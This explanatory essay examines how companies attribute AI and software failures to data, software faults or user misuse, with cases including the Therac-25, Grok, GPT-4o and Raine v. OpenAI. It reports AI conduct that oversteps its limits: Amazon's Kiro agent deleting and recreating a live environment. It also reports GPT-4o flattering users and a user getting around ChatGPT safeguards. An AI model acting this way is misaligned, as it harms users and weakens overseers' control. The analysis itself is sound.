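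For pretraining, they compare writing with an easier task, which is to answer yes or no to the question "Is this statement valid?" Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training source and half are false ones picked at random. A language model gives some probability to every statement it could produce, so anyone can turn it into a yes-or-no classifier. Let *E* be the number of plausible false statements. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/*E*, count that as a "yes". Then:

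**share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes-or-no test) − *V*/*E* − δ**

*V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often the training source does.

The proof covers the two ways of failing the test. If a false statement gets a "yes", the model must give it a fair amount of probability and will sometimes write it. If a true statement gets a "no", the model has given it too little probability, and the missing probability must go to other statements. In a well-calibrated model, it cannot go to statements above the cutoff. The true statements below the cutoff cannot hold much of it either, because they are few and each gets at most 1/*E*, so most of it goes to false statements. The 2 is there because each kind of item makes up half the test.

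A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test and δ is one point, at least 18.5% of the model's answers will be false. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

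Birthdays also show where such errors come from. No pattern connects a person to a date, so a model can't infer a birthday that is missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training source mentions birthdays ten times, with six mentions of Einstein's, two of another physicist's, and two from obituaries of people who appear nowhere else. Because two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions from the same source are estimated to be of people missing from the training data. A calibrated model that answers anyway will get nearly all of those birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

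The rule of thumb is that the error rate will be at least the share of facts seen once. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, and one of them depends on the number of training examples, *N*:

**error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ**

*E* is the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million examples and 20% seen once, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% before subtracting δ. With one million, it falls to about 8%. With ten thousand, the correction exceeds 20%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for training sets that small.

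Curation can fix any particular gap of this kind. A vendor that added a reliable register of birthdays would prevent most errors about the birthdays it lists. But no such register exists for most of what people ask about, and each new batch of text brings more facts that appear only once.

Some errors have even less to do with data. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, counted correctly. If the two learned from similar data, as the researchers assume, the fault lay in DeepSeek-V3 itself. The researchers also list wrong training text and dataset shift as causes, and they expect errors in real data to push error rates above their minimum.

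### Tests that reward guessing

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing that persists after post-training on the tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could gain a point but never lose one.

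They propose telling the model in each question how sure it should be. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

***p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)**

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% an error costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. At 75% it costs 3, although the paper prints 2.

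Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about drug doses, and both have learned the answers to 60. The cautious model answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the guessing model attempts them all and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing | 60 | 70 |
| Errors cost 1 point (threshold 50%) | 60 | 40 |
| Errors cost 3 points (threshold 75%) | 60 | −20 |

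The usual scoring rule ranks the guessing model first, even though it gave 30 wrong doses. A company that picked its models by that score would keep choosing the more dangerous one, however clean the training data was.

OpenAI's explanation of hallucination counts against the idea that vendors always blame data. Its post *Why language models hallucinate*, which accompanied the paper, instead blamed "standard training and evaluation procedures" that reward guessing. When the paper appeared in Nature in May 2026, its title had changed to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

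The explanation counts for less than it might, because "evaluation" here means scoring models on public benchmarks. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe on its own wards needs a different kind of test. The explanation also spreads responsibility across the field, since outside groups run many of these benchmarks and every developer competes on them. OpenAI could train its own models to decline to answer more often without waiting for anyone else, though they would lose some places on the leaderboards.

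### Objections and tests in 2026

Kalai and Vempala's original framework uses an odd definition of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the source of the training documents. By that rule, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true, and "basilar ganglia" would be a fact if the phrase was in the medical reports that Med-Gemini learned from. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from errors and assuming that all the training data are valid. That assumption is fine for proving that clean data are not enough, but it makes the theorem of little use for estimating how much harm dirty data do.

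A different objection is that a wrong answer need not come from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also repeat common human misconceptions. And when *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, models from different families consistently gave high figures for wrong answers. If the guessing model in the example were 90% sure of its 30 wrong doses, it would still give them under the proposed scoring with a 75% threshold. Penalties stop a model from answering only when it has some sign that it may be wrong. Other research that Kalai and colleagues cite has found such signs inside models, so the information may be there even when the stated percentage is useless.

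Researchers have also begun to use the scoring idea outside the big benchmarks. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies it to products that search a set of documents before they answer. It deducts 4 points for an error, so a product should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. The test does not include the penalty in what the products are given, because it measures how they behave as sold. A hospital could run the same kind of test before buying an assistant for its clinical guidelines. *I-CALM* (2026) instead puts the rewards and penalties into a model's instructions during use, which a deployer can do without the vendor's help.

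*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares several ways of marking multiple-choice tests, including one in which the model must label each answer as low, middle or high confidence. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The middle label gives the highest expected score when the model is between two-thirds and 80% sure, and the high label does so above that. The model can still guess without losing points, but only if it marks the guess as low confidence, and a doctor could use that label.

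### Removing data on purpose

Developers can also curate data by removing it, and in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published figures on the effect of doing so. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was due for release with open weights, so anyone would be able to download, run and modify it. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, that the company had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report.

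In Moonshot's controlled test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. This is a cleaner comparison than the face-recognition companies offered, because Moonshot measured the model with and without the change. But Moonshot ran the test itself, and Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* at the launch that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out.

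The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Yet the filtered model was still better at hacking than the one it replaced, according to InternetUA. Moonshot had tried to preserve the model's general programming ability, much of which is probably useful for attacking software as well as writing it.

For an open model, a modest reduction may still be worth having. Moonshot cannot monitor or withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's computer, but every copy keeps the effects of a change to the training data. A determined user could try to train the missing skills back in. Removal also works only on material that the developer recognises as harmful. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still leave a model misaligned, behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

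## Blaming a software fault

A *software-fault explanation* attributes an error to a bug, a logic error or one faulty change. It gives the vendor a specific fault to find and patch, and a date on which to declare the problem fixed. Fixing a bug may take only an afternoon, whereas repairing a model through its data usually means training it again. Waymo has recalled the software of its driverless cars on this basis, and regulators have codes for software problems in medical device reports. The explanation is often true, but engineers who have found one real fault may stop looking. The best-known example of this in medicine dates from the 1980s.

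### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients at four clinics. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files.

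For shallow tumours, the machine used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out and weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the stronger beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose of radiation.

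An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had developed over several years, partly from older code. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It assigned a probability of 1 in 100 billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

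The first known victim, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was not possible. The clinic's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver the electron beam without spreading it, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. He later estimated that the woman, who lost her breast and the use of her arm, had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

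Seven weeks later, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five times during one woman's treatment, each time showing that it had delivered no dose. The operator, used to harmless faults, kept pressing the key to proceed. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The company could not reproduce the failure, but it suspected one of the small switches that told the computer where the turntable was. It redesigned that part of the machine and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet it told the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner suspect that the company based the figure on the failure rates of switches and other safeguards and left out software.

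A consultant for the Hamilton clinic wanted more than a new switch arrangement and recommended a device to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation protection bureau also asked for such a device, and wanted the machine to end a treatment after a dose fault so that the operator could not continue it. AECL did not install the device. Instead of making the machine end the treatment, it lowered the limit on how many times an operator could proceed from five to three.

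In December 1985 a woman at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff suspected her heating pad, but an X-ray showed that its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury. It gave two pages of technical reasons and said there had apparently been no similar cases, although the Hamilton accident had happened seven months earlier. The hospital settled on "cause unknown". Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had promised that improvement of five orders of magnitude. Although he wrote this after a second patient had been burned, it is unusually direct evidence that a vendor's account of one failure stopped a hospital from recognising the next.

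On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. It displayed a dose that was too low, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was trying to get up from the table when the second burst hit him. He died five months later. AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine without reproducing the fault, reportedly said it could not overdose a patient, and suggested an electrical problem. An outside firm found no electrical problem, and the clinic started treating patients again. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received a fatal overdose.

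By then AECL had blamed a switch, ruled out its machine as the cause, and suspected an electrical problem. The software explanation came from the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, who worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54 at will by typing quickly. AECL's engineer tried the next day, but succeeded only after Hager told him how fast to type.

After the operator entered the type of treatment, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but it cleared a flag too early and so stopped checking after the first magnet. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and finished within the eight seconds, a separate part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

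### One bug after another

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to take the cap off the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and it declared the machine defective in May 1986. In June AECL proposed to correct the editing fault and add a circuit that would cut off the beam after an abnormal pulse. The FDA asked for a test plan and documentation, and the two sides exchanged revisions for months while clinics kept using the machine.

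In January 1987, before the changes had reached the clinics, a second patient at Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April. A different bug caused this overdose. During setup, the software repeatedly added 1 to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. The operator had pressed "set" just as this happened.

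Ed Miller of the FDA said the same thing had probably happened at Hamilton. If so, AECL repaired a switch in 1985 and left the real fault in place for another eighteen months. Nobody can confirm this, and the causes of the first three accidents remain unknown.

AECL called its correction for the counter simple. A senior FDA official had not yet evaluated it, but wrote that even if it worked, he was "not convinced" that the software had no other dangerous faults. In February 1987, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and the suspension lasted until August. The final plan corrected both known bugs and made more than twenty other software changes. It also added the independent turntable sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier, and hardware that would stop the beam after a single abnormal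 pulse, whatever the software did.

Clinics did much of the work of getting the machine fixed, forming a user group and sharing information that AECL had not given them. The Vancouver clinic had already added its own interlock, which AECL described as redundant. In March 1987 the users, the regulators and the company met and agreed in one day on what the machine needed, though AECL refused to show the users its source code. When the company submitted test results for the editing repair, an FDA reviewer found that the results appeared to prove the repair did not work. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

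The older Therac-20 had the same editing bug that killed two people in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the bug, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

Leveson and Turner concluded that correcting each flaw as it was found had not made the Therac-25 safe, because "there will always be another bug". They thought blaming an accident on a software error was nearly as useless as blaming it on human error. If software were the whole cause, the only remedies would be to make it perfect or not use it. They pointed instead to the missing interlocks, AECL's failure to follow up reports, its weak engineering practices and its unrealistic risk figures. They had no access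 to AECL's internal development records, so they inferred some of this from letters and testimony. Unlike a patch, which removes one source of error, an interlock also catches errors from sources that nobody has found yet.

### How companies explain chatbot failures

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that replies to people on the social network X. In May 2025 it repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said someone had bypassed its review of changes to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. xAI reversed the change, promised further checks, and published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could at least read them. The Decoder (2025) reported that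 xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, which suggests that whatever it did then did not prevent a recurrence.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and within days people had attributed the failure to its training data, its users and its code. Before xAI had explained the failure in full, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quoted Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University. He said that such models first learn from unfiltered online text, and thought that recent changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce the toxic parts. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. xAI's later statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduced, blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot. The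 company said that old code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X for 16 hours, and that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". It removed the code and restructured the system around it.

OpenAI's explanation of its flattering GPT-4o update broadened as the company investigated. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed these changes had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

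OpenAI also explained why it had not stopped the release. None of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". No engineer could have found that mistake by searching the code. Within days OpenAI returned to the previous version, and it promised to test for flattery and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

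Anthropic attributed a decline in its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs, meaning faults in the systems that run the models for customers. Users had suspected other causes, but the company denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load and said the problems "were due to infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also admitted that its evaluations had not detected what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the case as resolved on 17 September, five days after the company announced that it had found the root causes.

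In a similar case in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's programming assistant and two related products to three separate changes. In one, engineers had meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every turn after that. InfoQ (2026) reported that staff had not noticed the problems partly because they used different versions from the public.

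This time customers had their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that the assistant had begun to edit straight away more often, instead of researching the problem first. Anthropic's account described similar symptoms but did not confirm all of her claims. Without waiting for the vendor, a customer with those records could show that the product had changed, but not why.

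| Failure | Cause the company gave | Immediate repair | Longer-term change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the system prompt | Reversed the change | More checks on prompt changes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old code in an update | Removed the code | Restructured the surrounding system |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes in combination | Returned to the previous version | Tests for flattery; behaviour can block a launch |
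| Claude, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Corrected each bug | Changes to internal processes |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Three product changes | Resolved all three | Broader tests, gradual releases, staff on the public version |

These accounts are evidence that vendors' explanations do not always lead away from evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed faults in their own work, admitted that their tests had missed them, and promised better tests. But a promise does not ensure better testing, and Anthropic had to explain a second set of undetected faults seven months after the first. The promises also concerned the vendors' own testing, and none of the repairs gave outsiders a way to check the cause.

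### Testing a cause by replay

An investigator with the right access can test a claimed cause by reproducing the failure and changing one element at a time. She starts with the saved input and the same system version and settings. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, she repeats the run enough times to learn how often the failure occurs. Then she replaces the model, the instructions or one of the tools.

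A hypothetical hospital assistant looks up a child's weight and calculates a drug dose at 15 mg per kilogram. For a 20 kg child, it recommends 660 mg instead of 300 mg. The vendor's engineers see a wrong calculation and call it a model error, but a replay, with results also invented for this example, suggests that the model did not cause the error.

| What the investigator changed | Wrong doses in 20 runs |
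|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 |
| The model | 18 |
| The instructions | 19 |
| The weight tool | 0 |

The tool had returned the weight in pounds, as "44" with no unit, and the model had treated it as kilograms. Suppose the vendor skips the replay and trains the model on corrected examples. The model learns to divide every weight by 2.2, the doses come out right, and the repair passes every test at the time. Months later the hospital notices the fault in the tool and changes it to return kilograms. Because the model still divides by 2.2, the same child now gets about 136 mg, less than half the proper dose.

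In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) warn that treating every failure as a model error can teach the model to compensate for broken parts. They built a customer-service agent for food delivery in seven regions and retrained it on its own failures. A failed conversation could be the fault of the model, the written procedures, a tool, the surrounding software, or the judge that had marked it as a failure. Their process therefore assigns a cause first, then sends faulty components to the people who maintain them and retrains the model only on its own mistakes.

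Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model due to be replaced. The improvement came from the whole process, so it is unclear how much sorting failures by cause contributed. An outside AI model did most of the sorting and could also make mistakes. But the reviewers kept inconclusive cases apart from confirmed failures, and in simulations they checked whether a refund had gone through instead of relying on the agent's account.

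Changing one element at a time can mislead when causes combine. Removing the old code may have been enough to stop Grok's posts in July, but that would not show that the model played no part, because a different model might have ignored the same material. To support its claim that the cause was independent of the model, xAI would need to test whether other models fail in the same way with the old code. If replacing either the code or the model stops the failure, the correct entry is "several causes", and the company can repair either or both.

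OpenAI ran into the same difficulty before its release, having tested many adjustments separately before combining them. Adding each change alone to a good version cannot reveal a failure that needs two changes together, but removing each change alone from the bad version can. Removal doesn't work when either of two changes is enough to cause the failure, because the other change is still there. Testing every combination takes eight versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten. When the changes are to training, each version may need its own training run, so OpenAI's "may have played a part" was probably as much as it could honestly say within a week.

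Smaller changes are easier to test. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100. The company's first tests found no problem. After users complained, it ran *ablation* tests, which remove one part of a system and measure the difference. These showed that the instruction lowered quality by 3%, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*. Anthropic then withdrew the instruction.

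Sometimes engineers cannot reproduce a failure. AECL's engineers could not reproduce one because they typed too slowly, and they took its absence as a sign that their machine was safe. AECL should have recorded the cause of the 1985 Hamilton accident as "unknown". It would then have been harder for the company to refuse the independent turntable sensor, which made sense whether the fault lay in a switch or in the code.

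Agents that save notes for later use need a further test after the repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that measures of immediate success "cannot distinguish a stopped event from a repaired cause". Suppose the hospital assistant had written itself a reminder that weights arrive in pounds. An engineer could correct the tool, restore the original model and get the right dose in a fresh session, while the assistant on the ward still followed the reminder and halved doses. The replay has to include the agent's saved notes, and someone has to repeat it after the agent returns to work.

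## Blaming the user

A replay reuses the user's input, so it cannot show whether the user should have entered it. A *misuse explanation* attributes an error or harm to how someone used the system. The product can then stay the same while the user gets a warning, a training course or a closed account.

People use "misuse" for three different situations. *Malicious use* is using the system to do harm on purpose. A *breach of terms* is any use that the vendor's contract forbids, even if nobody means harm, as when a 15-year-old opens an account without asking a parent. The third is ordinary use that the maker did not plan for, such as a nurse checking a child's dose in a program built for adults. Engineers and lawyers call this *foreseeable misuse* if the maker could have predicted it from ordinary human behaviour. A vendor that blames "misuse" without saying which kind can prove a breach of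 terms while letting the public imagine something worse.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in what Courthouse News called the first known wrongful-death suit against the company. They wrote that ChatGPT had been "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever their son expressed.

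The family's case is about OpenAI's decisions. The *First Amended Complaint* lists design defect and failure to warn, each under negligence and strict liability, which can make a company pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The family alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They later added a claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on such conversations in May 2024 and February 2025. Futurism reported that they based this claim on changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

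In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. To the extent that anything had, it blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, as quoted by Futurism. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* lists several rules that OpenAI said Raine had broken. They prohibited him from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide or self-harm, and getting around its safety measures. OpenAI also cited a term telling users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth.

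OpenAI also argued that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He said OpenAI was faulting Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to TechSpot.

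Defence lawyers routinely plead every defence they might need, so the list of five kinds of improper use is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believes. The word "unforeseeable" matters because, under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if the use was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce the damages in proportion to the user's share of the fault.

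The argument from the terms fits badly with that rule, since a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. By October 2025 at the latest, OpenAI also knew how common such conversations were. It estimated then that about 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people out of some 800 million.

OpenAI's claim that Raine got around the safety measures is stronger, because a user who knowingly defeats a safeguard has done more than ignore a contract. But how easily a distressed teenager could do that also depends on the safeguard. The 100 referrals are evidence that the safeguards worked many times, but also that ChatGPT detected the danger many times and continued the conversation.

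The transcripts matter most, and at first the public could not see them. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected portions that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the chats under seal because they were sensitive. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

### What changed while the case waited

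OpenAI gave a different account of its product on the day the family sued. Its post *Helping people when they need it most* said that safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might at first point someone to a hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that went against its safeguards. The post discussed the product in general and conceded nothing about Raine, but it attributed safeguard failures to the product three months before OpenAI's lawyers blamed the user.

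OpenAI's fixes matched the engineers' account. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to the company's *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI then announced parental controls at the end of September (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, according to TechSpot, though it relaxed some of its mental-health restrictions a month later.

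An autumn model update raised the share of satisfactory responses on suicide and self-harm from 77% to 91% in OpenAI's tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Unsatisfactory responses fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of about three-fifths. The company also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, where it had described a weakness in August. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, but OpenAI chose the tests.

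In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up gradually. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that now lets adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support.

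Most of this work is evaluation, monitoring and redesign, with very little data curation or tightening of terms of use, so what a vendor tells a court can be an unreliable indicator of what its engineers do. What prompted the work is harder to establish, because OpenAI said some of it was already under way, and the company faced pressure from lawsuits, the press and regulators at the same time.

The repairs also do not prove that the earlier product was defective. California does not let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. But the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this protection does not extend to strict liability, so the difference between the family's negligence and strict liability claims could decide whether a jury hears about the parental controls.

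A judge joined the Raines' case with eleven others on 3 February 2026 and paused them all until a new judge could take over. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, lawyers for other families welcomed it as a way to address the shared claim that GPT-4o, the model involved, is a defective product.

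By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There has been no reported ruling on the misuse defence.

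OpenAI's filings also describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service" and not a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court accepted this argument, the strict-liability claims could fail before anyone had to decide whose fault the death was. A federal judge in Florida rejected a similar argument from the chatbot company Character.AI because the claims there concerned specific design features. Character.AI has since barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The National Law Review article also notes that the families may find it hard to prove what a safer design would have written instead, because nobody programs a language model's individual sentences.

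In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, such as rating its app for ages 12 or 13 and over. This charge makes the user's conduct less important, because a state that sues over what a company told parents does not have to show that any particular teenager followed the rules.

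### Amazon and the 80% threshold

Vendors can also blame a customer's settings. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition with its default settings to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mug shots, and got 28 false matches. The program gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the pairs that score above a threshold, 80% by default. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

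Amazon replied that an 80% confidence threshold was suitable for recognising hot dogs, chairs or animals, but not for identifying people. A spokesperson said the company advised police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud division, soon recommended 99%, and reported that Amazon had compared members of Congress with more than 850,000 faces at that setting and found no false matches.

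The technical point is sound. The ACLU's test involved more than 13 million pairs of faces, so the 28 errors amount to about two in a million. In a search that large, even a tiny error rate produces false matches, and a higher threshold removes many of them. It also removes some true matches, which is why a customer might want a lower one. But Amazon's test used a different collection of faces and did not show what police were doing.

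The sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, was the best-known police user of Rekognition. In January 2019 it told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Its deputies saw the five closest faces, whatever their scores, and were supposed to judge for themselves. By Amazon's account the office was using the product wrongly, but Amazon had promoted it as a model customer.

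Amazon described the failure as a wrong setting, so its fix was to advise customers. Its guidance recommended a 99% confidence threshold for police work, but it left the default at 80%. Changing the default would have taken little work and protected the customers least likely to read the guidance, though customers who relied on the lower setting would have had to change it back.

### The outage that Amazon called user error

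In December 2025 a 13-hour failure in Amazon's cloud business affected a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon answered that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

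Anyone with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but Amazon's answer doesn't address whether a competent engineer would have done so to solve a minor problem. Permissions that are safe for a cautious human may not be safe for an agent that works quickly and weighs the options differently. According to the Financial Times, staff had treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and given it the same access, and they did not require a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes.

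Amazon then made that approval compulsory for access to live systems and added staff training. Only the training fits the description "user error". Compulsory review protects the system whether a person or an AI tool proposes the change. Amazon was the vendor, the deployer and the engineer's employer, so it could not shift the consequences of another failure to anyone else. That may be why it chose a better remedy than its explanation implied.

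### Why device engineers say "use error"

Medical device engineers gave up the phrase "user error" on purpose. The international standard for designing devices that people can use safely, IEC 62366-1, defines a *use error* as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. The committee behind the standard explained that such errors come from carelessness much less often than from poor design of the controls and displays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same term in its 2016 guidance on human factors, with a similar definition. (Regulators' recall data have a code for usage problems as well.)

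The term "use error" leaves the cause open, whereas "user error" blames the user before anyone has investigated. When a nurse enters a dose ten times too high, that is a use error, and the investigator still has to find out whether the decimal point was hard to see, the nurse was exhausted, or the pump should have rejected the number.

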